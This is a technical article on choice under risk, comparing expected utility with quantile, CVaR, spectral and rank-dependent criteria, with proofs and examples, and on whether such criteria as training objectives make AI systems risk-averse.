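# Non-expected-utility objectives in AI training and decision-making under risk

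## Choice under risk and the criteria in dispute

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. Under expected utility theory, the prevailing account, the agent gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is, averages those numbers by probability, and takes the option with the highest average. Most machine learning works similarly. Holland and Tanabe (2023) point out in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* that good performance in the field typically means a small average loss, where a loss is a numerical penalty for a mistake.

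However, a system with an excellent average result may still fail disastrously one time in a thousand, and in some uses that failure is what people care about. Researchers have therefore borrowed criteria from finance that depend on the bad end of the distribution, such as a low quantile or the average of the worst tenth of results. These criteria violate independence, one of the axioms from which expected utility theory follows, and many decision theorists regard that axiom as a requirement of rationality. Whether this should trouble people who train AI systems depends first on exactly what the criteria are and what they are used to evaluate.

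### Lotteries, utilities and the four axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Two lotteries are enough for most purposes. Safe pays $40 for certain, and Risky pays $100 or $0, each with probability one half. Both come from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for making AI systems unwilling to gamble with resources.

A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery L with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

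EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

If utility equals dollars, Safe has an expected utility of 40 and Risky has 50, so an agent who maximises expected utility takes Risky. But the theory doesn't require utility to increase linearly with dollars.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the averaging in expected utility theory from conditions on preferences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four of these conditions. The notation A ≽ B means that the agent likes lottery A at least as well as lottery B.

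- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.
- Independence: for all A, B and C, and every p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Here pA + (1 − p)C stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

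Independence is the axiom in dispute. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explains its appeal with a coin toss that decides whether the agent gets C or its pick of A and B. If the agent gets C, its pick makes no difference. Otherwise, it faces the same choice it would have faced without the coin. So the coin seems to give it no reason to change its preference between A and B. Now suppose C is $0 and comes up 80% of the time. Under independence, an agent that prefers Safe (a sure $40) to Risky (a 50% chance of $100) must also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 10% chance of $100, which not everyone finds obvious.

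The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which are also what distinguish the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. One can construct it from the agent's choices. If u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, then u($40) is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between a sure $40 and a gamble that pays $100 with that probability and $0 otherwise. If that probability is 60%, then u($40) = 0.6. Risky has an expected utility of 0.5, so this agent chooses Safe without violating any of the axioms.

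### Reward, return and policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving scores. At each step the program finds itself in some state, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward over an episode, that is, one run of the task from start to finish. Often later rewards count for a little less. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, write the return as

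G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1. When developers train a language model this way, the policy is the model itself, an episode is commonly a single answer, and the reward is a grade for that answer.

The environment is random, and often the policy is too, so the return is random. Each policy therefore produces a lottery over returns, and training a policy means choosing among these lotteries. For example, suppose a task has one step and two actions, Safe, with a mean return of 40, and Risky, with a mean return of 50. A policy that chooses Risky with probability q has a mean return of 40 + 10q. Standard training raises the mean return, so it pushes q towards 1.

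The standard method rests on what Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook on reinforcement learning, call the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. This is a stronger claim than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh apply the theorem's four axioms to whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and obtain a utility for each trajectory, but they need an extra axiom to write that utility as a plain sum of rewards. An agent can therefore maximise something other than the mean return and still be an expected utility maximiser. Some of the criteria below are of this kind, and others are not forms of expected utility at all.

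### The criteria

Below, X is a payoff, such as a sum of money or a return, and more is better. Some of the machine learning literature uses losses instead, so the bad tail is the upper one. For example, Holland and Tanabe's tail average at level 0.95 covers the largest 5% of losses, which corresponds to a level of 0.05 here.

The quantile at level τ, which in finance also goes by the name of value-at-risk, is the smallest x such that X is at most x with probability at least τ:

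Q_τ(X) = min{x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ τ}.

Risky yields $0 or less with probability exactly 0.5, so its 0.5 quantile is $0. At any higher level, the quantile is $100. A quantile is a single point of the distribution, so it doesn't depend on how much worse the outcomes below it are.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, averages over the tail instead. Loosely, CVaR at level α is the mean of the worst α share of outcomes. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, give a definition that holds for any distribution:

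CVaR_α(X) = sup over b of { b − (1/α) · E[max(b − X, 0)] }.

The CVaR of X is the highest score that any benchmark b achieves, where the score is b minus 1/α times the average amount by which X falls short of b. For Risky at α = 0.5, any b between 0 and 100 scores b − 2 × 0.5b = 0, because the payoff falls short by b half the time. Benchmarks outside that range score lower, so the CVaR of Risky is 0. For Safe, the best benchmark is 40, which has no shortfall, so the CVaR is 40.

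Many texts use a shorter formula for CVaR, the mean of X given that X is at or below its α quantile. This formula is exact when X is continuous, but it can be badly wrong for discrete lotteries. For example, the 0.8 quantile of Risky is 100. No outcome exceeds 100, so at α = 0.8 the formula averages over all outcomes and gives 50. The true CVaR is 37.5, which ranks Risky below Safe. CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α falls towards 0.

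Spectral risk measures generalise this. They are weighted averages of all the quantiles,

SRM_φ(X) = ∫₀¹ Q_u(X) φ(u) du,

where the weights φ(u) are non-negative, never increase as u rises from the worst outcomes to the best, and integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of 1/α on the worst α share and nothing elsewhere gives CVaR. Moghimi and Ku work with several gentler spectra, partly because CVaR throws away all information about good outcomes, a defect for which they borrow the phrase "blindness to success". One is a mixture of the mean and CVaR. Another, the dual power spectrum with exponent 2, has φ(u) = 2(1 − u), which leaves the better half of outcomes a quarter of the total weight. Risky then scores 25.

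Economists and philosophers reached a similar place by another road. In rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982 and Lara Buchak later defended as a theory of rational choice, one orders the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, and computes

V(X) = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(X ≥ xᵢ)) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summing over i = 2, …, n.

The agent starts from the utility it is sure to get and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r is convex, say r(p) = p², an improvement that occurs in only a small share of cases gets less weight than its probability. With this r and utility linear in dollars, Risky is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, the same as under the dual power spectrum. The two match because a spectral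 risk measure is the special case of rank-dependent utility with linear u and convex r, where r(p) is the weight that φ puts on the best p share of outcomes.

The exponential criterion looks different from all of these. Its utility function is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw),

where w is the agent's wealth and a > 0 sets the degree of caution. Forethought recommends it as the ideal for AI systems and uses a = 0.01 as its running example. Economists speak of constant absolute risk aversion, CARA for short, because the agent's wealth has no bearing on which bets it accepts. The reason is a line of algebra: adding a fixed sum c to every outcome multiplies each exp(−aw) by the same factor exp(−ac), and a common positive factor cannot change a ranking. Other concave functions lack the property. With u(w) = √w, a penniless agent takes Safe (6.3 against 5) and an agent that already has $1,000 takes Risky (32.25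 against 32.39).

In machine learning the exponential criterion often appears under the name tilted or entropic risk. For payoffs it is −(1/a) log E[exp(−aX)]. This is the sure sum that the agent would value the same as the lottery, about $38 for Risky when a = 0.01, and it ranks lotteries in the same order as the expected utility does.

| Criterion | Safe | Risky | Ranked first | When Risky comes first |
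|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 50 | Risky | always, for this pair |
| Quantile at 0.5 | 40 | 0 | Safe | at any level above 0.5 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 40 | 0 | Safe | at levels above 5/6 |
| Spectral, φ(u) = 2(1 − u) | 40 | 25 | Safe | if φ gives the better half a weight above 0.4 |
| Rank-dependent, u(x) = x, r(p) = p² | 40 | 25 | Safe | if r(0.5) is above 0.4 |
| Exponential, a = 0.01 | 0.330 | 0.316 | Safe | if a is below about 0.0082 |

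### Two sources of risk aversion

Five of the six rows put Safe first, but not all for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a single cup. A second cup is worth nothing to this person, so their utility function is concave, meaning that each additional unit adds less than the one before, and the one cup has a higher expected utility than the coin flip. The other enjoys every cup as much as the last, so their utility is linear, but they would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very valuable upside. They choose the one cup because of how they weigh worse cases against better ones, an attitude that the encyclopedia calls global sensitivity.

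In expected utility theory, risk aversion can only take the form of concave utility. The exponential criterion is concave utility, so it satisfies independence. Forethought noted in an online discussion that its proposal recommends diminishing marginal utility, which is compatible with maximising expected utility. Quantiles, CVaR and rank-dependent utility with a curved r reweight the probabilities or discard part of the distribution, and no fixed utility function reproduces their rankings across all lotteries.

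If Risky pays $1 million instead of $100, its CVaR at 0.5 and its 0.5 quantile are both still 0, so an agent that maximizes either still takes the $40. An agent with the exponential utility function switches to Risky, which now scores 0.5 against 0.330; a prize of $108 would have been enough. However, an agent can be extremely cautious and still maximize expected utility. Exponential utility never rises above 1, so an even chance of any prize is worth at most 0.5, while a sure $70 is worth 0.503. This agent would therefore take $70 over an even chance of any prize, however large, and still satisfy all four axioms. Conversely, an agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² takes the million-dollar gamble but violates independence in other choices. Identifying the source of an agent's caution therefore requires a pattern of choices rather than a single one.

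A designer who applies a concave function to the return and trains on the average of the result stays within expected utility. She departs from it if she instead leaves the return unchanged and replaces the average with a measure such as CVaR.

### The training objective and the learned preference

The discussion so far applies to an agent that chooses by a criterion. A criterion can also guide a model's training, but the finished model need not choose by that criterion, even if it was trained on one such as CVaR.

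Suppose developers train a language model on mathematics problems and maximise the CVaR of its grades, so that its worst answers drive the learning. The model may well make fewer terrible mistakes. But the training involved no money or gambles, so there is no particular reason to expect the model to use CVaR when it is offered a choice between Safe and Risky. Conversely, developers could give a model a reward of 1 whenever it picks Safe and 0 whenever it picks Risky, and maximise its average reward. That objective is risk-neutral, but if training succeeds, the model will avoid risk in those choices.

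It matters whether an argument concerns a training objective or the preferences a system acts on. For instance, the objection that someone could exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences applies to a system that acts on such preferences, but not to a training objective, which makes no trades.

Developers also do not get exactly the preferences they aim for. Forethought concedes that current alignment techniques are "blunt instruments", and treats the exponential function as something for training to approximate. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to choose cautiously when little was at stake, and then tested it on gambles with astronomically high stakes. The share of safe choices rose from 2% to around 70% with the best methods, one of which was supervised fine-tuning,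 the imitation of example answers. Much of the caution carried over, but if the training had installed one fixed and sufficiently cautious utility function, one would expect the model to take the safe option nearly every time. This evidence is indirect for CVaR, since the researchers trained the model on choices between gambles and used no tail criterion. If anything, a model trained on the CVaR of its mathematics grades seems less likely to acquire the intended preferences, because it would not have practised choosing between gambles as Qwen3-8B did.

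## Mathematical proofs on whether quantiles and tail averages are expected utilities

The claim that a criterion is "really" an expected utility can mean three things. The strongest is that a single utility function ranks every lottery as the criterion does. A weaker claim is that for each decision problem, some utility function gives the same best option as the criterion, though different problems may require different functions. The weakest is that a utility function predicts how an agent using the criterion responds to small changes in a lottery. For quantiles and CVaR, the first claim is false, the second is true, and the third is only partly true.

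### One utility function for every lottery

At level 0.5, CVaR and the quantile both rank Safe (a sure $40) above Risky (an even chance of $100 or $0). Now suppose that a fair coin comes first. On heads the agent gets $1,000 whatever it chose, and on tails it gets the lottery it chose. This turns the two options into

- Safe+, which pays $40 or $1,000, each with probability 0.5;
- Risky+, which pays $0 with probability 0.25, $100 with probability 0.25 and $1,000 with probability 0.5.

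The worst half of Safe+ pays $40, so its CVaR at 0.5 is 40. The worst half of Risky+ pays $0 or $100 with equal probability, so its CVaR is 50. The 0.5 quantile is 40 for Safe+ and 100 for Risky+, because Risky+ pays $100 or less with probability exactly 0.5. An agent that maximises either criterion therefore switches from Safe to Risky.

No fixed utility function can reproduce the switch. Whatever u is, the term for $1,000 appears in both expected utilities and cancels:

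EU(Safe+) − EU(Risky+) = ½ · [EU(Safe) − EU(Risky)].

The coin halves the difference and leaves its sign alone, as the independence axiom requires.

The same argument works at levels other than 0.5. Suppose the agent gets a lottery X with probability m, where m is at least α, and otherwise gets a prize larger than anything X can pay. The worst α share of this mixture is the worst α/m share of X, so the mixture's CVaR at α equals the CVaR of X at the milder level α/m. If m = α, the tail includes all of X and the agent ranks options by their means, which is why the values above were 40 and 50, the means of Safe and Risky. For every α below 1, CVaR and the mean rank some pair of lotteries differently, so CVaR violates independence at every such level. The quantile changes more drastically, since at m = τ the agent judges X by its best possible outcome.

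In training, the mix of tasks changes how cautious the objective is. If an agent always scores higher on the easier half of its episodes than it ever does on the harder half, then maximising CVaR at 0.5 over all episodes is the same as maximising the mean score over the harder half.

Quantiles also violate the continuity axiom. At level 0.5, a quantile maximiser prefers a sure $100 to Safe, and Safe to Risky. A one-in-a-million chance of getting the sure $100 instead of Risky lowers the chance of $0 to just under one half, and the quantile jumps from 0 to 100. Every mixture of Risky and the sure $100 has a quantile of either 0 or 100, so none is exactly as good as Safe. CVaR has no such jumps when payoffs are bounded, and of the four axioms it violates only independence.

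*Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2012) contains a proof that clearly shows where expected utility depends on the independence axiom. The proof represents each preference for A over B as a list of probability changes, A − B, and collects these lists in a set. Independence makes the set convex, meaning that any blend of two changes the agent likes is another change it likes. Zero is not in the set, since no agent strictly prefers a lottery to itself. A plane therefore separates the set from zero, and the coefficients of that plane, one for each outcome, are the utilities. This construction fails for the CVaR maximiser, which likes both the change d = Safe − Risky and the change Risky+ − Safe+ = −½d. Adding the first change to twice the second gives zero, so no plane can have both changes on its positive side.

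### A different utility function for each problem

Within a single problem, though, a CVaR maximiser always chooses as some expected utility maximiser would. The proof rests on the formula that the previous section used to define CVaR, which comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*:

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − X, 0)]/α }.

Suppose one raises the benchmark b by a cent. The first term grows by a cent. The shortfall b − X also grows by a cent, but only in the cases where X is at or below b, so the second term costs P(X ≤ b)/α cents. Raising b pays as long as P(X ≤ b) is below α, and stops paying once that probability exceeds α. The best benchmark is therefore the α quantile of X. At that benchmark only the worst α share of cases can have a shortfall, and the average shortfall over all cases is α times the gap between b and the mean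 of that share. So

b − (1/α) · α · (b − mean of the worst α share) = mean of the worst α share.

This is why Rockafellar and Uryasev could advertise a technique that calculates the quantile and optimises CVaR in one go.

We can check this with b = 100 and α = 0.5. Risky+ falls short of b by 100 a quarter of the time, so its average shortfall is 25 and its score is 100 − 25/0.5 = 50. Safe+ falls short by 60 half the time, so its average shortfall is 30 and its score is 100 − 30/0.5 = 40. Both scores match the direct calculation.

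For a fixed b, the expression in braces is an expected utility, with the utility function

u_b(x) = b − max(b − x, 0)/α.

This function rises with slope 1/α up to the benchmark and is flat beyond it, so it is concave, and an agent that maximises its expectation is risk-averse in the ordinary way. Wang and colleagues use the fact that an agent can search over options and benchmarks in either order. If the search ends with option A and benchmark b*, then A has the highest CVaR available, and its expected utility under u_b* equals that CVaR. No option's expected utility under u_b* exceeds its own CVaR, so none exceeds A's. A therefore also has the highest expected utility under u_b*, and any option that ties with it has the same CVaR.

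A quantile maximiser also has a matching utility function, which is a step function. Consider lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and let t be the highest τ quantile that any option achieves. A lottery's τ quantile is at least t exactly when it pays less than t with probability below τ, or equivalently, when it pays at least t with probability above 1 − τ. Some option meets this condition by the definition of t, so the option most likely to pay at least t meets it too, and its τ quantile is also t. An agent can therefore maximise the τ quantile by maximising its probability of getting at least t. That probability is the expected value of a function equal to 1 at or above t and 0 below it, which Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016) call a target utility function in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*.

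With discrete payoffs, every option that maximises the chance of reaching t also maximises the quantile, but the converse can fail. Two options that reach $100 with probabilities of 60% and 90%, and never exceed it, both have a median of $100. A median maximiser is indifferent between them, while an agent with the step function prefers the second. With continuous payoffs, every quantile maximiser also maximises the chance of reaching t. Gilbert and Weng (2016) warn in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may choose badly if it counts only outcomes strictly above the target as successes. With a target of $100, such an agent would prefer a 40% chance of $1,000, and otherwise nothing, to a sure $100, although the gamble has a median of zero.

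The table applies these utility functions to both pairs of lotteries, with α and τ at 0.5.

| Score | Safe | Risky | Safe+ | Risky+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, shortfall function with b = 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Expected utility, shortfall function with b = 100 | −20 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Chance of reaching $40 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Chance of reaching $100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
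| CVaR | 40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Quantile | 40 | 0 | 40 | 100 |

An agent with any one of the four utility functions either takes Safe and Safe+ or takes Risky and Risky+. The CVaR maximiser behaves like the agent with b = 40 in the first problem and like the agent with b = 100 in the second. The quantile maximiser's target changes between the two problems in the same way.

The equivalence provides a way to maximize CVaR by guessing a benchmark, solving an ordinary expected utility problem and adjusting the guess. In a task with several steps, the agent must also keep track of how far it still is from the benchmark. But the equivalence doesn't make CVaR an expected utility theory of what the agent values, because the right benchmark depends on which options are available. It is a quantile of the best option's outcomes, so in general one learns it only by solving the problem, and adding an attractive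 new option may change the benchmark for all the old ones.

Gilbert and colleagues adjust the guess by repeatedly halving the range of possible targets. At each step, they compute the best achievable chance of beating the midpoint. If that chance is above 1 − τ, the true target lies higher, and otherwise it lies lower. Locating the best quantile to within a dollar in a range of $1,000 takes ten rounds. Gilbert and Weng treat the case where the agent doesn't know the probabilities and has to learn them by trial. Their program improves its policy quickly while slowly adjusting the target up or down. They tested it on a model of the game show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* with τ = 0.3. Over ten million learning steps, the best achievable chance of reaching the target oscillated less and less and settled at 0.7, as the theory predicts.

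The steep slope of u_b makes it harder for an agent to learn from samples. Compare a lottery that pays $1 with probability 1 − α, and otherwise nothing, with one that pays $1 with probability 1 − α + ε. Their means differ by ε. Their CVaRs are 0 and ε/α, so at α = 0.05 the difference is twenty times as large, although the samples look nearly alike. Wang and colleagues build on this pair to prove that, for α below one half, any learner choosing among A options over K trials can face a problem in which the total CVaR it forgoes is at least of the order of √(AK/α), compared with √(AK) for the mean. At α = 0.05 the extra factor is about 4.5.

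### Tossing a coin between options

Independence has a consequence that Dentcheva and Ruszczyński prove as a lemma: an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and a coin toss that decides which one it gets. CVaR fails this test in one direction only. Each benchmark's score for a mixture is the average of its scores for the parts, and the best benchmark for the mixture cannot beat the separate best benchmarks for the parts. Hence

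CVaR(pX + (1 − p)Y) ≤ p · CVaR(X) + (1 − p) · CVaR(Y).

The inequality can be strict. At α = 0.5, a sure $50 has a CVaR of 50, and so does a lottery that pays $100 with probability 0.75 and $0 otherwise. A fair coin toss between the two pays $0 an eighth of the time, $50 half the time and $100 otherwise. Its worst half consists of the $0 cases and three quarters of the $50 cases, so its CVaR is 37.5. The agent would therefore give up money to avoid a coin toss between two options it values equally.

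A quantile maximiser has no such aversion. Let X and Y have τ quantiles q and q′, with q ≤ q′. Below q, each lottery's cumulative probability (the chance of that payoff or less) is under τ, so the mixture's is too. At q′, both lotteries' cumulative probabilities have reached τ, so the mixture's has too. The mixture's quantile therefore lies between q and q′, and if q and q′ are equal, the mixture has the same quantile. Quantiles therefore pass the test for indifferent options, but they still violate independence. As Gilbert and colleagues emphasise, the quantile of a mixture is not the average of the quantiles. For example, the 0.5 quantiles of Safe and a sure $1,000 average $520, but the 0.5 quantile of their mixture, Safe+, is $40.

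Under either criterion, a mixture never scores above the better of its two parts, so an agent that can choose either part outright gains nothing by randomising.

### Small changes and local utility

Experiments had shown by the early 1980s that people systematically violate independence, which cast doubt on a large body of economics built on expected utility. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, responded by asking how much of that analysis survives without the axiom. His answer uses the idea behind a tangent line. A curve is not straight, but close to any point a straight line approximates it. Similarly, a score V that is not linear in the probabilities may be nearly linear around a given lottery P:

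V(P*) − V(P) ≈ sum over outcomes x of U(x; P) · (change in the probability of x).

The coefficients U(x; P) form the local utility function at P. The agent behaves as if it maximised the expected value of this function for small changes in probability, but the function may differ at another lottery.

Some results about expected utility also hold for a smooth V. The simplest example in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries* (Machina, 2000) concerns shifts of probability from a lower payoff to a higher one. An expected utility maximiser welcomes all such shifts exactly when its utility function never decreases, and an agent with a smooth V does so exactly when none of its local utility functions ever decreases. This includes large shifts, because they can be built from small ones.

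CVaR is the highest of many scores, each linear in the probabilities, and near P the highest score is the one whose benchmark b is the α quantile of P. The local utility function of CVaR at P is therefore u_b with b set to that quantile. Consider a lottery that pays $0 with probability 0.25, $100 with probability 0.5 and $1,000 with probability 0.25. At α = 0.5 its quantile is 100 and its CVaR is 50. Because u_b is 200 higher at $100 than at $0, moving one percentage point of probability from $0 to $100 should raise CVaR by 0.01 × 200 = 2, and the new CVaR is 52.

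The prediction can fail for larger moves. If thirty percentage points of probability move from $100 to $0, the local utility function predicts a CVaR of −10, but the true value is 0 because the move also changes the quantile. Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, notes that the method has this limit in general, because the local function changes under large changes in risk. For CVaR, a local prediction never exceeds the true value, because every benchmark gives a lower bound.

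The method also needs V to be smooth. Machina's early work assumed a demanding form of smoothness, Fréchet differentiability, which requires the approximation error to shrink faster than the distance between the two lotteries, whatever the direction of approach. CVaR does not meet this condition. If the middle payoff in the same lottery rises from $100 to $101, CVaR rises by 0.5, but the local utility function is flat above 100 and so predicts no gain. If the payoff instead falls to $99, CVaR drops by 0.5, while the predicted loss is 1. As the change in payoff gets smaller, these errors shrink only in proportion to it, not faster.

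Machina shows that rank-dependent utility in general has such kinks in the payoffs. Chew, Karni and Safra had recovered much of the theory in 1987 by using weaker notions of smoothness. Machina's later paper shows that results about changes in probability typically still hold for rank-dependent preferences, but results about changes in payoffs typically do not. Treating a CVaR maximiser as an approximate expected utility maximiser may therefore work well for a choice that makes a disaster slightly less likely, but poorly for one that makes it slightly less severe.

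The method can fail even for changes in probability when more than one benchmark is best. At α = 0.5, every benchmark from 0 to 100 is best for Risky. Moving one percentage point of probability from $0 to $100 raises the CVaR from 0 to 2, but moving one from $100 to $0 leaves it at 0, so no single utility function predicts both changes.

Quantiles are even harder to approximate with a local utility function. For a lottery with a few separate outcomes, a small change in probability usually leaves the quantile unchanged but occasionally makes it jump. A useful local utility function exists only if payoffs are spread smoothly around the quantile q, with density f(q). This function is a step of height 1/f(q) at q, so the agent behaves locally as if it were trying to reach a target.

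### Yaari's dual theory

Quantiles and CVaR belong to the theory Yaari (1987) presented in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, which has its own independence axiom. The usual axiom mixes the probabilities of two lotteries, so that a coin decides which one the agent gets. Yaari's axiom has the same form but mixes their payments, so that the agent gets a share of the money from each.

Suppose the agent in the running example receives half the payment of its chosen lottery plus half of $1,000, with no coin involved. Safe becomes a sure $520, and Risky becomes $500 or $550. At level 0.5, both CVaR and the quantile still rank Safe first, by $520 to $500. But the exponential utility function with a = 0.01, which ranked Safe above Risky at full stakes, now ranks Risky first. The fixed $500 doesn't affect this ranking, but halving the stakes brings the agent closer to risk neutrality.

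If the third lottery is random, its payments must be paired with those of the lottery it is blended with, best with best and worst with worst. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński express this by averaging the two lotteries' quantiles at each level. Because CVaR is an average of quantiles, the CVaR of the blend is the same blend of the two CVaRs, so blending two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportions doesn't change which is preferred. The same is true of the quantile at any single level.

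In Yaari's theory the agent values money linearly and distorts probabilities. This is rank-dependent utility with u(x) = x, and the risk function r, which applies to the probability p of doing at least so well, is

- for CVaR: r(p) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α);
- for the quantile: r(p) = 1 if p is above 1 − τ, and 0 otherwise.

CVaR gives an improvement no weight unless it reaches more than a 1 − α share of cases, and beyond that point the weight grows linearly with the share. The quantile gives an improvement either full weight or none. Chambers, Liu and Wang (2025), in *A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions*, count both as special cases of the dual theory. But the Experimental Economics Center's version of the representation theorem requires a continuous weighting function, so it covers CVaR but not the quantile, whose weighting function is a step.

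The shape of r also determines whether the agent is averse to risk. For CVaR, r is convex, so the agent never gains from spreading out payoffs while keeping their mean the same. A quantile maximiser can be reckless because its r is not convex. If it maximises the 0.5 quantile, it would give up a sure $40 for a 51% chance of $41 and a 49% chance of losing a million dollars, because the gamble's 0.5 quantile is $41.

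Quantiles are still useful because they need only an ordering of outcomes, so they work where an evaluator can grade results as bad, good or excellent but cannot say how much better one grade is than the next. Gilbert and Weng mention Amazon, which judged its cloud services by the 99.9% quantile to ensure that nearly all customers, not just the average one, got good service.

This indifference to scale nearly defines quantiles. If every payoff is transformed by a continuous function that never decreases, the quantile of the new lottery is that function of the old quantile. Fadina, Liu and Wang proved in 2023 that no other numerical summary of a lottery has this property, and Chambers and colleagues build on their theorem. Part of the argument can be seen by applying a rule with this property to Risky. The function x²/100 leaves $0 and $100 where they are and moves every amount in between,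 so Risky stays the same and its score must too. A score strictly between 0 and 100 would have moved, so (given that other such functions exclude scores outside the range) the score must be 0 or 100. The score is therefore one of the actual outcomes, which rules out the mean, and the full proof shows that the rule uses the same quantile level for every lottery.

Earlier characterisations needed more assumptions. In 2009, Chambers combined this invariance with a continuity condition and monotonicity, under which better odds never lower the score. Gilbert and Weng note that Rostek gave quantile maximisation an axiomatic basis as a decision criterion in 2010. Because of this invariance, making the utility function more concave does not change a quantile maximiser's choices, so a designer who wants a more cautious agent has to lower τ.

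Chambers and colleagues also prove a symmetrical result about operations that turn one distribution into another. The operations that commute with every change of utility scale are exactly the distortions of probability, and those that commute with every distortion of probability are exactly the changes of utility scale. This supports the old intuition that Yaari's theory is a mirror image of expected utility, but it does not convert one theory into the other. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that the economic applications are not yet clear.

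### CVaR as distrust of the probabilities

A CVaR maximiser can also pass for an agent that maximises the plain mean but doesn't trust its probabilities. Suppose an adversary may change the probability p_i of each outcome to some q_i, as long as the new probabilities sum to 1 and no q_i exceeds p_i/α. Then

CVaR_α(X) = min over permitted q of Σ q_i x_i.

At α = 0.5, the adversary can at most double any probability. In Risky+, it changes the probabilities from 25%, 25% and 50% to 50%, 50% and 0%, which lowers the mean to 50. In Safe+, it raises the probability of $40 from 50% to 100%.

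The proof needs only one line. For any benchmark b and any permitted q,

Σ q_i x_i = b − Σ q_i(b − x_i) ≥ b − Σ q_i max(b − x_i, 0) ≥ b − (1/α) Σ p_i max(b − x_i, 0).

Every reweighted mean is at least as high as every benchmark's score, and therefore at least as high as the CVaR. The adversary can bring the mean down to the CVaR by raising the probabilities of the worst outcomes to their limits until they total 100%, because the result is the mean of the worst α share. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 version by Chow and others for sequential tasks, in which the adversary perturbs the probabilities of the environment's responses to actions.

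This also shows why CVaR is not an expected utility. The adversary picks the worst reweighting for each option separately. If it had to apply the same reweighting to all options, the agent would be maximising an ordinary expectation.

CVaR guards against misjudging the frequency of known failures by a bounded factor, but not against failures that the agent's model leaves out. The adversary can only multiply the model's probabilities, so an outcome with probability zero stays at zero. At α = 0.05, a disaster that the model puts at one in a million is treated as having a probability of at most twenty in a million.

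By the worst-case formula, CVaR is a minimum of averages over payoffs, so splitting money between two investments never gives a CVaR below the weighted average of their separate CVaRs. Quantiles lack this property. Suppose two independent loans each lose $100 with probability 4% and otherwise earn $10. The 0.05 quantile of each is 10, because the probability of a loss is below 5%. With half the money in each, at least one loan fails with probability 7.84%, so the quantile falls to −45. A quantile maximiser would therefore refuse to diversify, even though diversifying improves the CVaR at 0.05 from −78 to about −47. This property is one part of what finance calls coherence. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) claim that CVaR is coherent even when the distribution is discrete, a case they regard as especially important in practice because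 many models rely on scenarios and finite samples.

A CVaR maximiser therefore likes to blend payments but dislikes tossing a coin between lotteries. These preferences are consistent because holding half of each loan is a different lottery from tossing a coin to choose one of them.

### Expected utilities in disguise

Some criteria look as unusual as CVaR and are ordinary expected utilities on another scale. The geometric mean is a familiar case. For a lottery with positive payoffs it is

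G(X) = exp(E[log X]).

The geometric mean G is the exponential of the expected logarithm, so it is not linear in the probabilities. But the exponential function is always increasing, so G ranks options in the same order as the expected logarithm does. For example, a coin toss for $20 or $100 has a geometric mean of $44.72, which beats Safe, which pays a certain $40. If each is mixed with a half chance of $1,000, the geometric means become about $211 and $200. The order is unchanged, as independence requires.

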